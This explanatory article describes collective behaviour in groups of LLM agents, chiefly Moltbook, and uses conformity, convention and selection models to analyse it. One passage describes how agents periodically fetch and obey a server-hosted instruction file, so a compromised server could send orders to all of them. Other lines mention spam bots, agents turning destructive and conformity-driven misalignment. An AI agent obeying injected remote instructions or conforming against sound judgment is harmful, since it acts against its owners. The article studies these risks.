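# Collective behaviour in AI agent groups that have no selection and no correctness checks

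## What it means for a group of agents to have no selection and no checks

Collective behaviour, in the study of animals, crowds and markets, is order in a group that arises from how its members affect one another. Researchers now look for it in groups of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which they set up to read and answer each other's messages. These groups can come to share words, habits and opinions, and to give most of their attention to a few messages. The order often has an obvious source, either a program that keeps the members that score well and discards the rest, or a test that rejects work that fails. Some groups show order without either mechanism. On one reading, the largest of these is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026.

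### Terms

The textbook definition of an agent comes from robotics and machine learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as performing actions, observing the effects and using that feedback to adapt what they do next. In their account, a language-model agent consists of the model and a "harness" of ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, calls the tools, stores the state and then calls the model again. Because the harness runs this loop, no human has to approve each step.

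| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A language model running in a loop, able to read, write and take actions without a human approving each step | An assistant that sorts its owner's email overnight |
| Multi-agent system | Two or more agents, where the output of one becomes input for another | Two assistants that negotiate a meeting time |
| Objective | A result that a system's design or instructions direct it towards | "Find the cheapest flight" |
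| Fitness function | An explicit rule that scores candidates so that a program can keep or copy the better-scoring ones | Running time, where the fastest programs survive |
| Selection pressure | Any process that copies or keeps some agents, messages or behaviours more often than others because of their traits | Readers repost short jokes more than long ones |
| Correctness check | A test of output against something other than the group's opinion | Running the code, or verifying the proof |
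| Emergent behaviour | A pattern at the level of the group that no member had instructions to produce | Fifty agents end up using the same nickname for a place |
| Engagement | The attention a message receives, counted in votes, replies, reposts or follows | Forty upvotes and twelve replies |

Selection pressure can exist without a fitness function, although writers often confuse the two. *How Information Evolves* (2026) contrasts classical genetic algorithms, in which the programmer supplies an objective and the program samples candidates according to their scores, with systems in which some patterns last longer and so are present more often when new combinations form. Nobody computes a score in these systems, but the statistical effect is the same as sampling by fitness. Human choices can also supply the pressure. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models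 users who choose and prompt AI assistants, and who tend to imitate users whose assistants earn more across a set of games. Some kinds of assistant spread and others die out, even though each user acts alone.

So a group without a scoring rule can still have selection. A stricter test uses *w*(*x*), the average number of copies that an item with trait *x* leaves behind. Selection is absent when *w*(*x*) is the same for every *x*. The mix of items can still change in that case, because in a finite group chance alone makes some items spread and others vanish.

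A fitness function also does not guarantee correctness. Van Duijn and colleagues describe EvolutionaryAgent, a simulated society in which agents that conform more closely to social norms are more likely to reproduce. Selection there is strong and explicit, but the score measures conformity, so an agent that follows a mistaken norm does well.

When agents in an open-ended simulation converge on a norm, it may have arisen from their interaction, or the models may have retrieved it from their training data. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that the two can be hard to tell apart. Their example is Project Sid, which placed up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents took up roles as farmers, miners and guards, and adopted rules on taxation. Nobody scripted this behaviour, but such roles and rules are common in human writing. A pattern can therefore meet the table's definition of emergent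 behaviour even if most of its content comes from training.

### Four kinds of group

Selection and correctness checks can each be present without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Correctness checks | No correctness checks |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search for better programs | Reddit's vote-ranked feed, or OASIS, its simulated counterpart |
| No selection | A coding team that must pass tests but drops no one; AgentVerse comes close | Generative Agents, a simulated town |

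Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has both selection and checks. A language model proposes programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the best go into the prompt for the next round. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) reports an experiment that compared three versions of this setup. One showed the model the top programs with their scores, another showed the top programs without scores, and a third dropped the selection. Hiding the scores made little difference to performance. The paper concludes that the choice of which programs the model sees matters more than their scores, because a score shows how well a program did but not why.

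A team of coding agents has checks but no selection if it revises its work until the tests pass, without rival versions or dismissals. AgentVerse is a published system that works roughly this way. Its agents recruit experts, decide together, act, evaluate the result, and repeat until the result is satisfactory. However, a new round of recruitment can change the team, which introduces a little selection, and the evaluation is a correctness check only when it involves something like running the code, not just a second model's opinion.

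Reddit's feed has selection but no correctness checks. Votes move posts up or down, and no step tests whether a post is true. OASIS simulates sites like Reddit and X with up to a million simulated users, and a recommender system chooses what they see.

Generative Agents has neither selection nor correctness checks. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built it in 2023 as a small town with 25 inhabitants, each with a written persona and a running memory. A user prompted one agent with the idea of a Valentine's Day party. Other agents passed the invitation on, and several turned up at the right time. Some weak filtering still occurs, because agents recall memories according to how recent, relevant and important they are, so some messages circulate for longer than others. A group with no selection at all is probably an idealisation that real groups approximate to varying degrees.

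Researchers disagree about where Moltbook belongs in the grid, and the dispute turns on details of how the site works.

### How Moltbook works

Moltbook is laid out like Reddit, but its users join differently. They are agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework by Peter Steinberger that runs in the background on the owner's machine and connects a model to messages, files and tools. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026), written in the site's first days, describes how an agent joins. The owner sends the agent a link to a text file named skill.md. The agent reads the file, downloads some companion files and registers through the site's programming interface (API). It then sends the owner a claim link, and the owner confirms ownership with a post on X.

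The same file includes an instruction for the agent to add a recurring task to its own list: fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it. Heartbeat.md is the instruction file, a text that the platform serves and agents carry out at regular intervals. On a typical visit, the agent checks the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next visit. Willison immediately saw the danger that a dishonest site owner, or anyone who broke into the server, could send new orders to every agent that follows the file.

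The instructions have not stood still. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared 41 archived snapshots of the site's instruction files and found six changes in the first weeks:

- 31 January: a limit of 100 comments a day, with 20 seconds between comments
- 5 February: a visit every 30 minutes, where the original interval was four hours or more
- 8 February: a cap of 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community in an agent's first 24 hours
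- 14 February: a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, m/general
- 25 February: a maths puzzle to solve before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following other agents
- about 1 March: a shorter routine that puts replies to activity on the agent's own posts first

Agents post in topic communities called submolts, where other agents can vote posts up or down and reply in threaded comments. Votes determine a post's score and, over time, its author's reputation total, called karma. Agents can also subscribe to submolts and follow each other. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes feeds sorted by *Hot*, *New* or *Top*. Moderators can pin or feature posts. Every new agent starts in the same five default submolts, so those five are far more visible than the rest.

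Moltbook grew quickly, but only for a short time. On 30 January its homepage listed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. Within three weeks, more than 2.8 million agents had registered, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026). By 29 March the site reported 2.36 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest record, with 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments collected up to 6 October. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen more than tenfold, though the site still received roughly 10,000 new posts a day at the end of that period.

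De Marzo and colleagues found that only 184,909 agents ever posted or commented. They report this as 12% of registered accounts, using an early count of 1.5 million, but it is under 7% of the later count of 2.8 million. The security firm Wiz traced the 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 accounts each. Spam bots also posted about 10 million comments in a small set of threads, about half of the collection's total, and De Marzo and colleagues excluded those threads from their analysis.

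Accounts of the site differ on whether humans can take part. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) states that they can only watch, while *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* states that the site does not restrict them. Each is partly right. The web pages give visitors no way to post, but the API accepts messages from any program with a valid key, and a person can write that program or dictate the text. The puzzle of 25 February makes this harder but does not prevent it, because a person can give the puzzle to a model.

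Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was acquiring Moltbook. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Meta did not disclose the price. It praised the founders' way of connecting agents through an "always-on directory" in a statement that appears in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. As of December 2026, Meta still owns the site, and it remains open. All six instruction changes in the list predate the sale.

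### Moltbook's disputed place in the grid

Moltbook's routine doesn't check whether posts are correct. The maths puzzle tests whether the poster is a machine, and no step runs the code or tests the claims in a post. The disagreement is about whether Moltbook has selection.

The evidence on whether Moltbook has selection is mixed. Chen and colleagues write that no platform algorithm sequences the content, which would make Moltbook similar to the simulated town. But they also quote a popular Moltbook post whose author complained that the site rewards "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability". That would make it more like Reddit, as would its *Hot* and *Top* rankings. Removing messages for what they contain is also selection, and between 9 and 16 February the platform removed 57,093 posts, 87% of which contained typical spam keywords. However, votes can only select where agents cast them,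 and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments received no upvote.

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whether agents or messages are being selected. Moltbook cannot copy a popular agent or rewrite an unpopular one, because an agent's configuration files are on its owner's machine. But a high-ranking post reaches more readers and can shape more replies. Moltbook thus has some selection among messages, of uncertain strength, and none among agents unless their owners supply it, for instance by copying the setup of an agent that does well. In *Into the mist*, an essay from the site's first week, Clark raises the possibility that someone could filter the posts for rich discussion, or for provable problem-solving, and train new models on the result. Either filter would extend selection to the agents themselves, and filtering for proven solutions would also add a correctness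 check.

### Whose objective, and whose intention

A group can lack an objective even when every member has one, as in a traffic jam, where each driver has a destination. Most of Moltbook's agents also work as personal assistants or coding tools, and their owners configure them through text files such as SOUL.md. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* points out that these files don't have to state what the agent should like or post about. One agent may therefore arrive with little beyond the site's own routine, and another with a product to sell. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blogger's tour of the site, supposes that owners' prompts range from "Post about whatever you want" to finished text for the agent to paste in, and adds that comments arrive too quickly for people to have written them all.

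Moltbook has no goal for the group as a whole: there is no state of the discussion that the site or its agents are meant to reach. Zerhoudi and colleagues go further and describe the agents as operating without genuine goals. That may be true of an agent that its owner never configured, but it is too strong for the population. Most of the posts that the platform deleted in February promoted cryptocurrency tokens, and somebody wanted those tokens to sell. The instruction file also gives every agent a common push, with its line that communities "need participation to thrive".

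"No designer intended it" is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that no instruction specified the behaviour, that nobody foresaw it, or that nobody wanted it. The Valentine's Day guests in the simulated town acted without a script, but the designers had built the town hoping to see such behaviour. No rule required Moltbook's posts to crowd into m/general, but this was easy to foresee for anyone who noticed that every posting example in the instruction files used "general" as the destination. In AgentVerse, agents sometimes volunteered to help their peers and sometimes turned destructive. The design called for neither, and only the destructive behaviour was unwelcome.

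The answer also depends on which designer is meant. A company that trains a model, a site that serves the instructions and an owner who writes the persona can each intend different things for the same agent. For example, the people who ran the bots specified and wanted the token spam, but the platform did not want it. Describing a behaviour as emergent, in the sense of the table above, means only that no instruction called for it. Whether it surprised anyone and whether it does harm are separate questions that need their own evidence.

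There are three competing explanations for order in groups like these. In the interaction view, which De Marzo and colleagues favour for Moltbook, agents produce the order by responding to one another, mainly by following majorities and what is already popular. In the engagement view, votes, replies and follows replace the missing objective and draw behaviour towards whatever attracts attention. In the third view, the behaviour existed before the group formed and comes from the models' training, their instructions and the wishes of the people who run them.

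## The view that interaction alone produces order nobody chose

The interaction view requires the fewest assumptions. Members of a group must respond to what is near them by some rule, and interact often enough for those responses to build on one another. They don't have to aim for the resulting pattern, and no process has to discard members that don't fit it. The idea comes from complexity science, where researchers explain a pattern by writing local rules, running them to see whether the pattern appears, and then changing one rule at a time to find out which ones it depends on. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to groups of language-model agents. It compares an agent to a cell in an animal's body, which is complicated inside but matters to the whole body mainly through its interactions with other cells.

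Two computer models made the idea famous. In John Conway's Game of Life (1970), every square of a grid is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. These rules are enough to produce small shapes that crawl across the grid. In Craig Reynolds's Boids (1987), simulated birds fly as a flock without a leader when each one avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' direction and speed, and steers towards the middle of the birds around it.

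The economist Thomas Schelling applied the same method to people, who, unlike grid squares and simulated birds, care about the result. He found that the group's pattern could be far more extreme than any of them wanted.

### Schelling's neighbours

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) imagined a population of two groups in which everyone makes one mild demand, that at least half of their neighbours belong to their own group. Anyone whose neighbourhood falls short moves to the nearest spot that meets the demand, without anticipating what the others will do.

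In a small example, six Os and six Xs stand in a ring. Each counts the two nearest members on each side as neighbours and is satisfied if at least two of those four are its own kind. The Os and Xs start in alternating order, which satisfies everyone because each member's adjacent neighbours are the other kind and the next ones out are its own kind. The sixth and seventh members then swap places.

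| Stage | The ring | Discontented members |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation | O X O X O X O X O X O X | 0 |
| One pair swapped | O X O X O O X X O X O X | 4 |
| After one round of moves | O X O O O X X X X O O X | 3 |
| After two rounds | O O O O X X X X X X O O | 0 |

In each round, the discontented members move in turn from left to right, choosing the spot on the right when two are equally near. The X in fourth place moves first, passing two Os to join the pair of Xs. Its arrival satisfies the sixth and seventh members, so they stay where they are. The O in ninth place then moves two places to the right. These moves leave three previously content members discontented. After those three move, the ring consists of one block of Xs and one block of Os. The average share of like neighbours has risen from 50% to 75%, although no member required more than 50%.

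Schelling's own first trial had 70 members in a line, ordered by random digits, and each member's neighbourhood was the four members on either side. Twenty-six members were discontented at the start. After they had moved, eight others were discontented, and after a second round of moves everyone was content. The members had sorted into six clusters, and 81.5% of neighbours were alike. Thirty of the 70 had no neighbour of the other kind. Here too, simply alternating the two kinds would have satisfied everyone. He got similar results on a board with 138 pieces, where the share of like neighbours rose from about half to about four-fifths.

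The sorting goes so far because each move affects other people too. When an X leaves, the Xs nearby lose a neighbour of their own kind, and the place it moves to becomes better for Xs and worse for Os. Some of the details are hard to predict without running the model. When Schelling made one kind scarcer, its clusters became larger, because fewer places had enough of that kind to start a cluster and its members all gathered in those places.

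Schelling wrote that "inferences about individual motives can usually not be drawn from aggregate patterns," and this applies to any group. If a researcher found Moltbook's agents sorted into like-minded communities, the sorting alone would not show that any agent wanted only like-minded company.

### Lewis on conventions

The members in Schelling's model disagree about where to live only because they are of different kinds. In many groups everyone wants the same thing, to match the others, and the only difficulty is that there are several ways to do it. The resulting shared choice is called a convention. It is one of several equally good options, and each member keeps it because the others do.

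The philosopher David Lewis, who built on Schelling's work, wanted to know how such a choice could exist without an agreement. Language was the hard case, since people can hardly agree on the meanings of words before they have any. His 1969 book *Convention* starts from what he calls coordination problems, situations in which the best action for each person depends on what the others do. One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or if both waited, they failed to reconnect. Residents settled on a rule that the original caller rings back. A rule that the other party does so, or the older of the two, would have worked almost as well.

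In Lewis's first definition, a regularity is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. The final version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, adds that a different regularity could have served the same purpose and that all of this is common knowledge. A convention is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. The first successful coordination can be pure luck, but the convention then sustains itself because people's conformity leads others to expect it, which gives them a reason to conform too.

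Lewis also counts as conventions some cases where the options are not equally good. In one, borrowed from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag together or rabbits separately, and a single deserter ruins the stag hunt. If they all hunt rabbits, each does best to continue, although all of them would eat better if they hunted stag together. Seumas Miller objects that this is not a convention, because a rabbit hunter doesn't care what the others do. Either way, a group can be stuck with an arrangement that every member would give up if the rest did.

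The difficult part of applying Lewis's definition to groups of language-model agents is that it requires members to have expectations about each other's expectations, and it is unclear whether agents have any. Philosophers raised a similar worry about people. Tyler Burge describes an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, yet their words are surely conventional. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) reports that later work has kept Lewis's core claim, that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems, and has turned to how groups arrive at them. That claim does not require a theory of what the members think.

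Arbitrariness may also be a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cailin O'Connor measures it by how likely an outcome was to emerge. By this measure, a nickname that would win in one rerun out of ten is more arbitrary, and so more conventional, than one that would win in nine.

### The naming game

Lewis explains why a convention lasts but leaves open how it starts. The naming game models how it starts, using agents that talk only in pairs but have to settle on a name for an object. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) gives the rules. Each agent starts with an empty list of names. At each step, a speaker and a hearer are chosen at random.

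- The speaker says a name drawn at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
- If the hearer doesn't know the name, it adds the name to its list.
- If the hearer knows the name, both agents delete every other name they have.

Here is a possible run with four agents, P, Q, R and S:

| Step | Speaker and hearer | Name spoken | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P to Q | blick (new) | blick | blick | – | – |
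| 2 | R to S | wug (new) | blick | blick | wug | wug |
| 3 | Q to R | blick | blick | blick | wug, blick | wug |
| 4 | S to P | wug | blick, wug | blick | wug, blick | wug |
| 5 | R to P | blick (match) | blick | blick | blick | wug |
| 6 | P to S | blick | blick | blick | blick | wug, blick |
| 7 | Q to S | blick (match) | blick | blick | blick | blick |

The outcome depends on step 5, where R knows both names and picks one at random. If R had said "wug", three agents would have had only "wug" on their lists, and the group would probably have settled on that name.

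Large groups go through the same stages. In a group of *N* agents, about *N*/2 names appear early on, because most of the first speakers have nothing on their lists. The names then spread, the lists grow, and few conversations end in a match. Eventually the lists overlap enough for matches to become common, and the group quickly reaches agreement. In Baronchelli's simulations with 2,000 agents, the number of names falls from about a thousand to one.

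Only one name wins because the more agents know a name, the more often it produces a match, and every match erases its rivals from two lists. Once every agent knows only that name, no conversation can change anything. The winner is arbitrary because the rules don't depend on any property of a name. If the names were swapped at the start, the same sequence of chance events would produce the same history with the names swapped. Each name therefore has the same chance of winning. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli later tested this prediction on language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025).

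This process resembles selection because some names survive and others disappear, but agents copy a name more often only because more agents already know it, never because it is shorter or clearer. The agents also do not die or multiply. In *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008) contrast their model on this point with evolutionary models of language, in which good communicators have more offspring. They also removed the scores that earlier versions of the game attached to each name, and the agents still reached agreement. Each pair still has a small incentive to match because a match counts as a success, but this is not a correctness check because it only compares a name with another agent's list.

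Agreement takes longer in bigger groups. The number of conversations needed grows roughly as *N*^1.5, so a group twice the size needs about 2.8 times as many in total, or 1.4 times as many per agent. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015) stresses that who talks to whom also matters a great deal. Baronchelli gives a growth rate of *N*^3 for agents who stand in a line and talk only to those next to them. A large group with only local contact could therefore look permanently divided while it is slowly converging. A small change to the rules, such as adding a parameter for how far agents trust what they hear, can also keep the group split for good.

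### The mean-field model of conformity

The naming game treats all options alike, but language models often favour one of them. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from the physics of magnets to study what happens when that preference conflicts with the majority. The model is "mean-field", which means that every agent responds to the average of the whole group and not to particular neighbours.

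Each agent supports option A or option B. A's lead, *m*, is the number of agents for A minus the number for B, divided by the size of the group, so it runs from −1 (all for B) to +1 (all for A). At each step, chance picks one agent, which looks at the group and chooses again. It picks A with probability

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through the origin. The majority force, β, is how strongly an agent is drawn to the majority option. At β = 0 the agent chooses either option with equal probability, and at high β it nearly always joins the larger side. The built-in preference, *h*, is how strongly the agent leans to A when the group is evenly split. It has the same units as *m*, so an agent with *h* = 0.1 that faces an even split behaves like an agent with no preference that sees A ahead by 55 to 45.

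The steady states follow in a few lines. Count an agent for A as +1 and one for B as −1, so that *m* is the group's average. The agent that chance picks had an average value of *m* before its choice. Afterwards its average value is *P* − (1 − *P*) = 2*P* − 1, which equals tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. The lead therefore tends to rise when tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] is greater than *m* and to fall when it is smaller, and it stays where it is when

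*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]

When agents have no preference (*h* = 0) and β is 1 or less, the only solution is *m* = 0, an even split. When β = 2, the solutions are 0, +0.957 and −0.957. The even split is now unstable, because any small lead grows until about 98% of the group is on one side. In this purest case of the interaction view, indifferent agents come close to unanimity, and chance determines which option wins.

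Now suppose that the agents lean towards A, so *h* is positive. Can the group still settle on B? On a graph, the steady states are the points where the curve tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] crosses the straight line *m*. Raising *h* shifts the curve to the left. The stable crossing on B's side and the unstable one next to it move closer together, meet, and vanish. At the moment they meet, the curve only touches the line, so the two have the same slope. The line's slope is 1. The curve's slope is β(1 − tanh²[β(*m* + *h*)]), which at a steady state is β(1 − *m*²). Setting this equal to 1 gives *m*² = 1 − 1/β, so on B's side

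*m* = −*s*, with *s* = √(1 − 1/β)

The steady-state equation also rearranges to *h* = artanh(*m*)/β − *m*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting in *m* = −*s* gives the largest preference that the group can override:

*h*c = *s* − artanh(*s*)/β

For β = 2, *s* is 0.707 and artanh(*s*) is 0.881, so *h*c = 0.707 − 0.441 = 0.266. The table gives the steady states for zero preference and for preferences below and above this limit.

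| *h* (β = 2) | Chance of picking A at an even split | Stable values of *m* | Unstable value of *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.957 and +0.957 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 60% | −0.930 and +0.973 | −0.203 |
| 0.4 | 83% | +0.992 | none |

At *h* = 0.1, a group can stay for a long time near *m* = −0.93, a metastable state in which only 3.5% of its members are on A, although all of them have a built-in preference for A. The unstable value of *m* corresponds to about 40% of members on A. Groups below that share tend to move towards B, and groups above it tend to move to A. At *h* = 0.4 the metastable state no longer exists, and even a group that starts unanimous for B ends up with more than 99% of its members on A.

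The limit rises with the majority force. At β = 3 it is 0.434, so the preference that was safe at β = 2 is no longer safe. An agent with β = 3 and *h* = 0.4 picks A 92% of the time when the group is evenly split, but a group of such agents can remain with about 4% picking A.

A finite group may stay in such a state for a long time, but not forever. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent that sees everyone else on B still picks A in nearly 3% of its choices. Eventually enough of these choices coincide to move the group across the border. The expected wait grows exponentially with group size, roughly fivefold for every ten extra agents, so a small group may soon leave a state that a large one would stay in for longer than any experiment could last.

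### From the models to real agents

These models establish that order can form without a plan, a common goal or selection among the members. They do not establish that order in any particular case formed this way, as the history of Schelling's model shows. *The Schelling Model* (2012) praises the model for showing how individual actions can lead to outcomes that nobody wants, but adds that it has nothing to do with the actual origins of racial segregation in America. Schelling himself left out organised discrimination and most of the effect of income, and allowed that individual choice might rank only third among the causes. A pattern that local choices could have produced may still have come from laws, money or, on Moltbook, an instruction file.

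To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to run the same group many times. If interaction alone creates the order, different runs should end with different winners, as they do in the naming game. If the order was already in the models, the same option should win nearly every time. The mean-field model allows for both outcomes and gives the boundary between them. Above *h*c, the group always settles on the option its members already favoured, and interaction only enlarges the majority, for instance from 83% to over 99%. Below *h*c, history can override the preference, but only if the other option has a head start. At *h* = 0.1, a large group that begins evenly split still goes to A, so an experiment that only used even starts would miss this effect.

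The models also assume that agents obey the rule. In the mean-field model every agent has the same β and *h*, sees the whole group and must choose when its turn comes. Najarro and colleagues point out that language-model agents, unlike the units of older models, are free to act or abstain. Most of Moltbook's registered accounts, for example, have stayed silent. Silence unrelated to opinion would mostly slow the process down, but if the agents that disagree are the ones that keep quiet, the majority looks larger than it is. De Marzo and colleagues note that agents respond to the opinions they observe and not to the group's true composition, so a minority that posts a lot can have as much influence as a majority. Measurements are needed to establish whether language models follow the tanh curve at all and, if so, with what values of β and *h*.

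Even supporters of this view partly accept the third explanation. Najarro and colleagues write that norms and roles in these groups form on the basis of what the models learned in training. An agent that joins the majority may have learned to do so from human conversation, in which case the rule comes from training and interaction only determines which option wins. Najarro and colleagues accept an emergent pattern as real only if it persists when incidental details of the set-up change. The trust parameter in the naming game shows why this test is needed, because agreement that seemed inevitable under one set of rules disappears under a slightly different one.

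The mathematics also doesn't show whether the resulting order matters. The equation for *m* is the same whether A and B are two spellings of a nickname or a safe and an unsafe way to handle a password. Agents lose nothing by all calling a place by the same arbitrary name, but Rousseau's rabbit hunters go hungry every day. To tell which case a group resembles, one has to know what the options are and what follows from choosing them, and the model includes neither.

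## The view that engagement takes the place of an objective

Models in the interaction view treat the options as interchangeable, or let them differ only in how much the members already like them. The engagement view starts from the fact that some messages attract more attention than others. Where no step scores posts for quality, agents see, imitate and repeat whatever collects votes and replies, so attention acts as a fitness function even though nobody designed one.

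Somebody did write the formula behind Moltbook's *Hot* and *Top* feeds, and it is an explicit rule that scores posts, but it rewards popularity and leaves open what makes a post popular. Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) deliberately built the pursuit of likes into the simulation in *Learning to Make Friends*. They gave their agents explicit social rewards because, without them, the agents' behaviour tended to collapse into purely greedy actions. The reward for self-presentation combines the share of an agent's actions that are posts with a score that rises with likes and falls with dislikes. Each agent receives its last reward before it plans its next move. According to the engagement view, a group can come to pursue likes in much the same way without any such instruction.

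### The feedback loop

On a site like Moltbook, the process would run as follows:

1. The site ranks posts by votes, so a post that collects votes moves up the feed.
2. A visiting agent fetches the top of the feed. These posts enter its context, which is the text that the model reads before it writes.
3. The agent writes something itself. Language models tend to produce text that is consistent with their input, so the new post is likely to share the subject, tone or format of what the agent has just read.
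4. Other agents vote on the new post. If the same features attract votes again, it moves up the feed too.

This loop can select among posts without rewarding or removing any agent. George Price, whose equation is the standard tool for such cases, allowed for this kind of selection. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) notes that he separated selection from reproduction and heredity, and held that it could apply to collections of inanimate objects.

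In a stronger version of the view, agents also learn from the votes they receive and start writing to get more. The loop doesn't depend on this, because an agent with no memory of its past votes would still imitate what it reads. Whether votes change agents at all is a separate empirical question. The loop also doesn't depend on developers training models for audience approval, which would be a more direct kind of selection.

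The loop works only if every step works. There must be enough votes to rank the posts, which is doubtful for Moltbook's comments, since nearly all receive none. Agents must also respond to what the ranking shows them. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, tested whether a ranked feed makes agents more active. Their agents discussed an invented mayoral election on a simulated platform with either a chronological feed or one of two recommender systems. At first each agent could take up to 12 actions per episode, and the feeds made no meaningful difference because nearly all agents were close to the limit. When the limit was 20, agents took 16.91 actions on average under one of the recommenders, 8% more than the 15.60 they took under the chronological feed.

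Sixteen actions on a feed of ten posts is implausibly many, so Sarangi and colleagues added prompts asking for more realistic behaviour. Stricter prompts narrowed or eliminated the difference between the feeds, and the strictest cut activity to about two actions per episode. More of the difference remained with a larger model. Ranking can therefore influence how much agents do, but in this experiment a few lines of instruction had a much larger effect.

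### The Price equation

Suppose that sensational posts become more common on a site. They may have inspired more imitations than plain posts, or agents may have made plain material more sensational as they passed it on. The Price equation separates these two causes. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives its standard form:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Let *z* be 1 if a post is sensational and 0 if it is plain, so the average *z̄* is the share of sensational posts. The number of imitations a post inspires is *w*, with average *w̄*. Δ*z* is the average difference in *z* between a post's imitations and the post itself, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the sensational share from one round of posts to the next. E is the average over the original posts.

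The first term on the right, selection, is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their averages. It is positive when sensational posts inspire more imitations than plain ones. The second term is the change in transmission. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) points out that a parent with few offspring contributes little to this term. Likewise, a post that nobody imitates contributes nothing to it, however an agent would have distorted that post.

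In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 posts are sensational and inspire 5 imitations each, while the other 80 inspire 1 each. The resulting 180 imitations make up the next round. In the first case, every imitation keeps the style of its original. In the second, models rewrite 30% of the imitations of sensational posts in a plain style.

| | Faithful copies | 30% of sensational copies rewritten |
|---|---|---|
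| Average imitations, *w̄* | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Selection, Cov(*w*, *z*) | 1.0 − 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Transmission, E(*w* Δ*z*) | 0 | 0.2 × 5 × (−0.3) = −0.30 |
| Change in share, Δ*z̄* | 0.64 / 1.8 = +0.356 | 0.34 / 1.8 = +0.189 |
| New sensational share | about 56% | about 39% |

If the process continues at the same rates, faithful copying raises the share of sensational posts to 86% in the second round and 97% in the third. With rewriting, the share reaches 53%, then 60%, and levels off at 62.5%. Toning posts down can therefore limit the spread of sensational posts without stopping it. With these numbers, sensational posts would die out only if models rewrote at least 80% of the copies.

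Transmission can produce the same trend without any selection. Suppose that every post inspires the same number of imitations, but models rewrite 30% of the copies of plain posts in a sensational style. The covariance is zero, yet the sensational share rises from 20% to 44%. The trend is therefore not in itself evidence for the engagement view. That view predicts a positive selection term, while an explanation based on the models' own habits predicts a positive transmission term.

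Researchers have already applied the equation to culture as well as genes. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) applies it to changes in the rules of online communities, and *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies it to strategies such as how much of a shared resource to harvest. Posts by language models are harder to analyse because an agent that has read thirty posts does not report which one it imitated, so a researcher has to infer *w* from similarity. The covariance is also only an association. If sensational posts tend to appear at busy hours, agents will imitate them more often even if they don't care about the style.

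Even with perfect data, the size of the selection term depends on how one splits the total. In the standard form, *w* appears in both terms. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a version that puts all the effects of *w* into the first term and leaves the second as a plain average of Δ*z*. For the example with rewriting, the standard form gives +35.6 percentage points for selection and −16.7 for transmission, while Okasha's gives +24.9 and −6.0. Both add up to 18.9 points, so anyone who claims that engagement explains a certain amount of a trend has to state which version they used.

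### Cumulative advantage

The worked example assumes that readers respond to something in sensational posts. Attention can also become very unequal among equally good posts, because posts that are already popular get more chances to attract attention. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, and its simplest model is the Pólya urn.

An urn contains one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. In a feed, each colour represents a post and each ball represents a vote. Two equally good posts start with one vote each, and each new visitor votes for one of them with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far.

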